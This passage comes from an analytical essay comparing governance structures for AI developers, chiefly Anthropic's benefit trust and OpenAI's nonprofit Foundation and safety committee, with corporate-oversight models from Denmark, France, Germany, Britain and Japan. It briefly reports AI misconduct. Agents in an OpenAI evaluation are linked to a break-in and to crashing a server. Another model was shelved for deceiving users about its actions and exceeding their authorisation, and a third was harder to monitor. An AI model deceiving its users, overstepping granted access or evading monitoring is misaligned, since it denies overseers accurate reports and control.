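The board's safety and risk committee, which Reuters describes, is made up of directors, so the trust affects the committee's work only through the directors it elects. A board can usually change a committee's membership and duties by an ordinary vote. A developer that wants such a committee to last should therefore establish it in the charter and require trust-elected directors to hold most of its seats.

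### When the founders leave

Founder control depends on at least three of the seven founders remaining eligible, which requires them to keep a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If fewer than three are eligible for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders would thus keep control for about a year and a half after the number eligible fell below three. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

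Before that happens, control could become more concentrated. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, but if only three remained, two would be enough. A developer copying this design could require a minimum of four votes, or reduce the share's voting power each time a founder leaves.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust will keep its seats as long as the Class T share remains. Reuters reports that the board will also become staggered, so only some of its seats will come up for election each year. This would slow an investor who tried to win the seats the trust doesn't control. The trust would matter more than it does now, because it would be the only group with special voting rights and investors would hold the rest of the votes.

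### Can shareholders remove the trust?

The original design gave three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could instead agree on a change with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This was meant as a safeguard against trustees who misused their power, and the required majority grew as the trust gained board seats.

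A press report has put the required majority at 85% of voting power. If this is correct, and the vote would be counted like one on a general matter, the founders could save the trust alone, because everyone else together would have only 49.9%. To remove it, the founders would need to add 34.9 percentage points to their own 50.1%. These would have to come from the remaining 49.9, so they would need about 70% of the Class A votes.

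The founders also own Class A shares, which makes their task easier. If they held 10% of the Class A votes, they would have about five more points and would need 29.9 of the 44.9 points held by other people, or about 67%. If the 85% is a share of all votes that exist, not just those cast, every shareholder who doesn't vote helps the trust. If a fifth of the other people's votes went unused, the founders would need about 83% of the rest.

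If the Class F share doesn't count, the founders' 10% of Class A votes would be too little to block removal, and they would need allies with slightly more than 5%. To push removal through, the founders would need another 75 percentage points, or about 83% of the other Class A votes.

A third possibility, based on thezvi's reading of the filing, is that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares would then matter, and the founders might not need outside investors. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the ones with the most votes have given up much of their personal gain from a higher share price. But they work for a company that the founders lead, and might find it hard to vote against them.

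On any of these counts, the trust is safer from investors than from the founders. Anyone assessing a similar trust should therefore look at the removal clause before the appointment powers, and check both the percentage required and which shares count toward it.

### Objections to the trust

Anthropic long kept the trust agreement private, so outsiders had to rely on summaries. Morley and colleagues wrote that shareholders who held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust, but did not give the percentage or the period. The prospectus has since made the voting rules much clearer. Still, a trust meant partly to reassure the public has little reason to keep its rules private, because publishing a voting threshold reveals no trade secret.

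Empty seats have also weakened the arrangement. In July 2026 the trust had four members and planned to appoint a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One of the four then left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs was appointed in October, which seems to have brought the number back to four, and four trustees can split evenly. One of the seven seats on Anthropic's board was also vacant in September. Some delay is understandable, because suitable people are rare and a poor appointment could do more harm than a vacancy. But the trust's rules could set a deadline for filling each seat and name someone to fill it if the trustees don't.

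The members' backgrounds have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The members named in 2026 include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and the head of a global health charity. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Limited safety expertise would be a more serious weakness in a body that reviewed models, since choosing directors mostly takes good judgement of people. Still, at least one trustee should be able to tell when the board has misunderstood a technical risk.

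Critics most often doubt that the trust makes any difference, since it has never visibly used its power against the company. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of stepping back from its safety commitments. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. One complaint is about the safety pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, two months before the trust's directors became a majority. Those directors could not yet have outvoted the rest of the board, but the trustees could have objected publicly.

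Defenders can reply that a power to remove directors works mainly without being used, because directors know who can replace them. The press has also reported that trustees influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of one model. If so, they did it by persuasion, since the Class T share gives them no authority over releases. That would be good evidence that Anthropic listens to its trustees, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it stopped listening.

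The trustees might not win an open conflict with Anthropic's investors and staff. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from investors and from staff with valuable shares brought him back within five days. TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and that he said it could not. That answer would reassure an investor, but perhaps not someone who wants the trust to be able to replace a chief executive, because Anthropic's staff and investors could put the same pressure on its directors.

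The founders also have influence over the trust itself. Their company's board chose the first trustees, and its chief executive must be consulted about new ones. The trustees still make the final choice, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive to put profit first. But a case from 2026 shows a gap in the rules. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Cuéllar, a legal scholar, became a trustee in January. By August he had left and Anthropic had hired him, according to Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing it, even without owning shares. Banning trustees from joining the company for two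 years after they leave the trust would remove most of the doubt this creates.

### Who oversees the trustees

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take the trustees to court, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of long-standing shareholders. The trustees also judge one another each year, when their terms end. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

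These checks are real, but the public, whose interests the trust is supposed to protect, cannot use any of them. If the trustees became too friendly with management, the company would have no reason to sue them, and most shareholders would have little. Shareholders would have more reason to sue if the trustees cost them money, and they might have an argument in court, because the trust's purpose includes balancing their financial interests against everyone else's. The threat of legal action is therefore likely to make trustees cautious about confronting the company. One-year terms can have the same effect, since a majority can quietly drop a colleague who is too critical.

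Companies owned by foundations also have to decide who oversees the people in charge. A developer setting up a trust could extend the right to enforce it to an outsider, such as a public official or a university the company doesn't fund. The outsider would need money for lawyers and access to the trustees' records. Letting anyone sue would go too far, because rivals and campaigners could tie the trustees up in court.

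Publishing an annual report would have fewer drawbacks. The trustees could list the major actions they were told about, the information the company refused them, the advice they gave and whether the company followed it. They could hold back sensitive details for a fixed period. Longer terms would also help, for example a single term of four or five years, with removal only for stated misconduct. Trustees would then not need to please anyone to stay, but a bad appointment would take longer to correct.

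## Legal form, second option: a nonprofit parent with a safety committee

A developer can also put a charity in control of the company. Like Anthropic's trust, a charity has a stated aim and no owners, but it also answers to a public official. In the US, state attorneys general supervise charities and can take their directors to court. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and kept the nonprofit in control when it set up a business arm in 2019. The nonprofit's board tried to use that control in 2023 and failed. Two states renegotiated the structure in 2025.

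### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members and full legal control of the business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat or vote on the board. On Friday 17 November four of the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

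Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, also sided with Altman, so the board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

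The directors relied on a few executives for their evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, based largely on material Murati gave him. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Nobody outside the company had investigated, so the directors had no report to show when staff and investors demanded reasons.

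The directors had no allies either. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Toner has said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy made the vote possible, but everyone whose support the board needed afterwards was hearing only Altman's side. The board also had no permanent successor ready, so staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a series of temporary ones.

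Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that a developer's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, even with a structure designed to do so, and that governments must therefore regulate. Toner said elsewhere that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

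Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected this account and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, of which OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted too fast and without giving him a chance to respond.

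These readings conflict on whether Altman deserved dismissal, but both are consistent with the board having handled it badly. It would have helped if the board had commissioned an outside investigation, secured a successor, and published a summary of its reasons on the day of the dismissal. But the board would still have faced employees with a great deal of money at stake and a rival employer willing to hire them all. Toner and McCauley's pessimism seems justified on that point, since a nonprofit's charter cannot make staff stay.

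### The agreement of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business and have the nonprofit run charitable projects instead. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were already reviewing its plans. After months of negotiation OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

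The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, much as the trust at Anthropic gets its power from Class T. The table shows the Foundation's main rights.

| Matter | What the Foundation can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Appoint them all, and remove them | Other shareholders can also remove some |
| Safety and security | Require safeguards or halt a release, through its committee | No public definition of what counts as safety or security |
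| Mission, sale of the company, new voting shares | Refuse written approval | Lasts only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares |
| Staff, research and models | Obtain what it reasonably needs, free of charge; its own board settles disagreements | The detailed contract is private |
| Board meetings | Send the committee's chair to all company board and committee meetings | The chair cannot vote there |

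*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, identifies a weakness in the first of these rights. A two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, which would be three directors on a board of nine. But if the Foundation's 26% of the shares counts in that vote, investors would need about 90% of the other shares to outvote it. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could punish a director for being too cautious but could not install one of their own.

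The most unusual term bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Instead of balancing profit against the public interest, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The rule's effect depends heavily on how the directors classify a decision. Suppose executives want to cut a model's testing from six weeks to two in order to launch before a rival. The directors must ignore the lost sales if they treat this as a safety issue, but can weigh them if they treat it as a scheduling issue. A developer copying the rule should list the decisions it covers, including the length of testing and the budget for safety work.

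The Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) puts its initial stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the stake was worth roughly $190 billion to $220 billion by September 2026. At that value, a 10% fall in the share price after a delayed release would cost the Foundation about $20 billion, or 20 times what it planned to give away in the following year. The coalition worries that the warrant in particular rewards speed. Anthropic's trust has no such conflict because it owns no equity, but it also has no fortune to spend on the public's behalf. Giving the Foundation's shares to a separate charity with no say over safety would reduce the conflict and keep the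 money available for the public.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four leaders (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee himself. He left the committee that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

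By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing a committee that could delay a release until satisfied that it was safe. The memorandum secures that power. The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can halt a release even if the model has passed every threshold in OpenAI's policy, so executives could not avoid a veto by relaxing the policy. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

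Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains those thresholds, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees the result. The committee acts last, as the directors did in 2024, so it needs its own sources of information.

The committee's resources appear limited. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for them full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Most were for grantmaking, and the Foundation still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the committee lacks staff, it is because the Foundation's board has not provided them.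 The Foundation has a contractual right to the resources it reasonably needs, and plenty of its own money. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would take 2% of the $1 billion it planned to spend in a year.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The memorandum required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano kept his job as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, but he recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the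 most obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's experts away from some of the center's most relevant work.

Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level, but believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

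Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's wording, which requires two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California's wording is odder. It requires one "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read literally, could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Critics have generally accepted that Christiano qualifies.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners a year after the agreement, complains that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit solely on its board. The count is correct. Not For Private Gain listed ten directors before Christiano joined, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. Some of the campaigners' other claims are weaker:

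- They describe the appointment as coming at the last minute, but it came about seven weeks before the deadline.
- They accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from a mission statement, but the memorandum keeps the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged.
- They write at one point that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, and at another that this took roughly two years. The longer period is right, since two of the four teams had gone by the end of 2024.
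- They claim the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. It actually requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably requests.

The overlap matters most when the committee and the company disagree. If the company's directors released a model that the committee had blocked, the Foundation's ultimate remedy would be to replace them, which by simple majority takes six of 11 votes. Kolter and Christiano have two of those votes, so at least four more would have to come from people who sit on the company's board, some of whom might be voting on their own removal. If the committee's other members have not changed since 2024, three of its five members are also company directors, so it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

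Sharing directors can help the parent's board understand the company. The 2023 board failed partly because it knew too little about the business, and a parent board made up entirely of outsiders could repeat the mistake. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's meetings without joining its board, and Kolter is entitled to everything its directors receive. A developer could give every Foundation director the same access. It could then require that most of them have no seat on the company's board, or at least allow only those who have no seat to vote on removing the company's directors. To manage the overlap, OpenAI currently gives the shared directors annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide.

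Critics also object to the directors' business interests. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a large customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that buy from OpenAI. The campaigners also point to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares, and to Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that OpenAI has discussed buying power from. They call this "self-dealing", which is an accusation, not a court's finding. A director with a conflict can still handle it properly by disclosing it and taking no part in the decision.

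OpenAI has not said much about how it manages its directors' conflicts of interest. When the Wall Street Journal examined Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor answered that Altman had been open about them and had followed the company's policies. In a letter to California's attorney general about an earlier petition, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations. Route Fifty reported that the company did not reply when journalists asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Under the memorandum, most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. The board easily meets this requirement if independence only means not being an OpenAI employee, since Altman is the only employee on it. It would do much worse if running a company that depends on OpenAI's models counted against a director. Publishing each director's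 conflicts and recusals would let outsiders judge the board's independence by their own standards.

### What the committee did in its first year

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that on other occasions its requests for more data had delayed a release. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, though nobody has published which models it delayed, for how long, or why. The committee could publish a short log of its decisions six months after making them without revealing much to rivals.

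The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their security evaluations on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the worst of the attack. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about any of this, and there is no public answer. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee's mandate covers development, so it had authority to intervene in testing, but it could do so only if it knew there was a problem. Its rules should require staff to report certain events to it within a day, such as a model gaining unauthorized internet access.

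The committee's best source of such warnings is the staff. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other bodies, they argued that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the committee should find out whether employees still feel able to contact it. It could also take evidence directly from the outside evaluators named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

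In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. Neither article says the committee was involved. Executives may have expected it to object, or they may have made the decision independently. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a product, but it can't be credited to the nonprofit.

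The committee's part in the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month is just as unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems with little human guidance. The company also found it harder to monitor than the previous model. The committee therefore had strong reason to explain publicly why it had agreed to the release, but the overview covers only the company's tests and safeguards.

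### Who can enforce the arrangement

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's has similar duties towards charities that operate there. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights, and must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The company must report publicly on its mission every year. The state can take disputes to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

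This is much more than the public can do about Anthropic's trust, but there are gaps. An attorney general who is notified of a change and dislikes it must still persuade a court to stop it. The Foundation has to pay for the state's outside experts when they review a change of control, but not when they review a safety decision. And the memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are best placed to say whether the company is listening to them. Adding the committee's chair to the quarterly meetings would take almost no effort.

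Private enforcement has so far failed. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was only advisory. The judge adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that Musk said he would appeal.

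*Musk v. Altman* therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its duties as a charity, or how much control a nonprofit must keep over a company it creates. But Kolter and Taylor testified under oath, and much of what the public knows about the committee comes from their testimony. The two sides also disagreed about whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI argued that the time limit began to run long before he sued, since it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, while Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's investment in 2023, the Daily Journal reports. A charity can drift from its purpose over several years, and a donor who waits until the drift is obvious may have missed the deadline. The attorneys general are better placed, because OpenAI has to tell them about the largest changes before it makes them.

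## Models from corporate governance in other countries and industries

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation are too new to have much of a record, but similar arrangements elsewhere have run for decades. Researchers have mostly measured their effect on profits, wages or accounting errors. A designer can learn how overseers behave from this work, but not how much safer overseers would make AI.

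### Danish companies owned by foundations

OpenAI's structure most closely resembles the industrial foundation, a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. The founder usually donates the shares, and cannot take them back. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Thomsen (2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish jobs, half of the country's research and development, and 70% of its stock market value.

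Most foundation boards choose their own members. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that members earned about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed companies earned. Their pay doesn't vary with profits. A state agency, the Foundation Authority, checks that each foundation obeys the law and its charter. Changes to the charter need the agency's approval, and it can replace the board, though it rarely does. It can't overrule ordinary business decisions.

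Economic theory predicts that such companies will do badly, because the people in charge don't gain from good results and investors can't remove them. In practice they are about as profitable as other Danish companies, though large ones do better than their rivals and small ones do worse.

Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Returns were highest when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. They were lower when none did, perhaps because the foundation needs someone to keep it informed.

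Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that board separation alone probably can't explain such a large gap. They also combined separation with five other features, such as separate offices, into an index. Each extra point went with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, but the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time. That test is weak because the boards hardly changed in five years. A company's index in 1998 predicted its later profits, but high profits in 1998 didn't predict a higher index later. This is some evidence that governance affected profits rather than the reverse.

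Denmark's savings banks offer a better comparison for an AI developer, because their problem was excessive risk. From 1988 the law let them become companies controlled by foundations, and it initially required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Only six of the 17 banks that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis, and part of the blame fell on foundation directors who had monitored them poorly. Parliament dropped the requirement for shared directors in 2011. Denmark later adopted a comply-or-explain rule that discourages industrial foundations from sharing a majority of their directors with the company.

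Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company's board. In the Danish data, returns were best at a level of overlap that would mean one or two shared directors at OpenAI.

Foundations seem to be patient owners. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that 1.5% of foundation-owned companies closed or disappeared in a merger during the study, against 2.8% of other companies. The difference from family firms was no longer significant after controlling for size and profits. Managers of foundation-owned companies left less often than other managers in normal times, but not after a loss. Foundations therefore still reacted to failure, at least when it showed up in the accounts.

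Some evidence also covers goals other than profit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Those ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are a rough guide to how companies behave.

A 2025 dispute over the board of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, showed how much power a foundation can have over a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over 25% of the company's shares but has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The company's directors wanted to add a few new members, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the company announced that the chair, the vice chair and five independent directors would leave (Novo Nordisk,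 2025). The four directors elected by employees stayed. On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well, for a planned two to three years.

Jacobsen and Rasmussen report in *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique* that Sørensen had criticised the old board for responding too slowly to problems in the American market. Chopping (2026) reports in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that Norway's state investment fund abstained on both his election and his re-election, citing concerns about shareholder protection. The foundation had enough votes to elect him without the fund's support.

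So a foundation can replace most of a board in under a month. But this one did so to restore growth, and a foundation with $200 billion invested in an AI developer might replace a board it thought too careful. Danish foundation directors mostly serve a founder who wanted the company to prosper. An AI developer's overseers may have to make it earn less, and the Danish evidence doesn't show that modestly paid directors would be as diligent about that. Fixed pay, separate boards and a state supervisor with a right to information would still be worth copying.

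### French companies with a mission

Since 2019, French companies have been able to call themselves *sociétés à mission* (companies with a mission), and more than 2,000 have done so. The law, available in English from French Business Law, requires such a company to write a purpose and specific social and environmental goals into its articles of association. The company must also set up a mission committee, separate from its board, that includes at least one employee. The committee's only job is to monitor how the company carries out its mission. It can make any check it thinks appropriate, the company must give it any document it needs, and it reports to shareholders every year.

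An independent body then checks the company's progress at least every two years. The decree in French Business Law's *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code* requires this body to be officially accredited and lets it see all relevant documents and visit the company's sites. Its opinion must state whether the company is meeting its goals, or why the body could not reach a conclusion. The company has to keep the latest opinion on its website for at least five years. Management chooses the body unless the company's articles of association provide otherwise, and the body can serve for at most 12 years.

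If the company misses a goal, a prosecutor or "any interested person" can ask a court to make it stop using the label, according to French Business Law's *Article L210-11*. Outsiders have no such right against a Delaware public benefit corporation.

Judging by their membership, the mission committees are fairly independent. Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues (2025) report in *Purpose-oriented oversight* that about 60% of members are neither workers, executives nor directors, and that more than half of committees include a scientist. KPMG (2023) studied 50 of these companies and found that outsiders were a majority on 68% of committees. However, 56% of the companies' reports lacked the verifier's opinion, so the public couldn't use it. Some of these companies may not yet have been due for their first check.

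Research on what the committees do is encouraging but limited. *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain, 2025) concludes that the committees go beyond reporting on performance and question whether management's decisions fit the mission. Levillain and colleagues add that this happens while managers are still working out a decision, when it is easier to change. Both studies describe how committees work, but neither compares similar companies with and without one. The researchers also belong to the research group whose theory helped inspire the law, which gives them some reason to see it favourably.

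The food company Danone was the first listed company to become a *société à mission*. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, in March 2021 after pressure from investors, and many people took this as proof that the status was weak. *La gouvernance de la société à mission* (Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues, 2022) treats the case as a test of the form. A mission can outlast the executive who championed it. The mission committee also had no say over who ran the company, so it is hard to fault the committee for failing to protect Faber.

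An AI developer could copy most of the French model by contract, including full access to documents, an accredited verifier and a published opinion that can be negative. The model's weak points are that the company writes its own goals and that the only penalty is losing a label. The goals would need to be specific, such as "complete an outside test for biological risks before each release", because a goal like "develop AI responsibly" would give a verifier almost nothing to check. A check every two years would also miss most releases, so the verifier would need to do one before each major model is released.

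### German boards with seats for employees

Large German companies have a management board of executives who run the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss them. Nobody may sit on both. If AI developers adopted this rule, Sam Altman could not be a director of OpenAI while running it, and Anthropic's founders would have to choose between managing the company and supervising it.

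In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 staff and half in larger ones, where shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). This is the opposite of choosing overseers with no ties to the company. The argument for it is that employees notice things outsiders miss.

A change in the law allowed a good test of the system's economic effects. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to reserve a third of their board seats for employees, but those founded later had to do so only if they had at least 500 staff. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. It found no effect on wages and could rule out one larger than about 4%. Companies with employee directors invested at least as much as the others, contrary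 to predictions that workers would take too much of the companies' money.

Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in 1991, and wages and productivity rose slightly. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) found that such reforms had no significant effect on wages or growth at the national level, though estimates at that scale are imprecise. One likely reason for the small effects is that employee directors are almost always in a minority. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* finds that the seats mainly help employees and management share information with each other.

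None of these studies measured safety or misconduct. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, yet the company fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Employee directors can pass on only what colleagues tell them, and they may not want to endanger jobs.

Elected employees would give an AI developer's oversight body valuable information, because the people who run safety tests are on the staff. But many employees hold shares, and most of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023. Giving employees one or two seats seems better than giving them half. Their representatives should be protected from dismissal and should not vote on matters that directly affect the value of their shares.

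### Comply-or-explain codes in Britain and Japan

Britain introduced its corporate governance code in 1992, when a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury responded to several corporate scandals. The code recommended that boards have at least three non-executive directors and that the chair not also be chief executive. Listed companies had to comply or explain why they had not. Under the current code, independent directors should make up at least half the board, not counting the chair.

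Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, compared British companies before and after the Cadbury code. Chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs when results were poor, mainly at companies that had adopted the code's recommendations. Since adoption was voluntary, some of these companies may already have been planning to become stricter. Still, the finding suggests that outside directors had some effect.

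Japan's 2015 corporate governance code, which is not legally binding, asked listed companies to appoint at least two independent outside directors. In the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the share of companies that had at least two rose from about a fifth in 2014 to about four-fifths in 2016. In 2021 Japan raised the standard for its leading companies to a third of the board.

Compliance is easy to count, but it doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Toshiba had adopted board committees with outside directors in 2003, long before the code. In 2015 investigators found that it had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion over several years. A former Toshiba chief financial officer had chaired the audit committee.

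These codes depend on investors who read the explanations and can punish companies for bad ones. Many investors would accept a poor explanation about AI safety if the product sold well, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote them. A code would suit simple structural questions, such as how many directors a nonprofit parent shares with its company. For decisions about whether to release a dangerous model, an explanation is useful only if someone other than investors can act on it.

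### Do independent directors make a difference?

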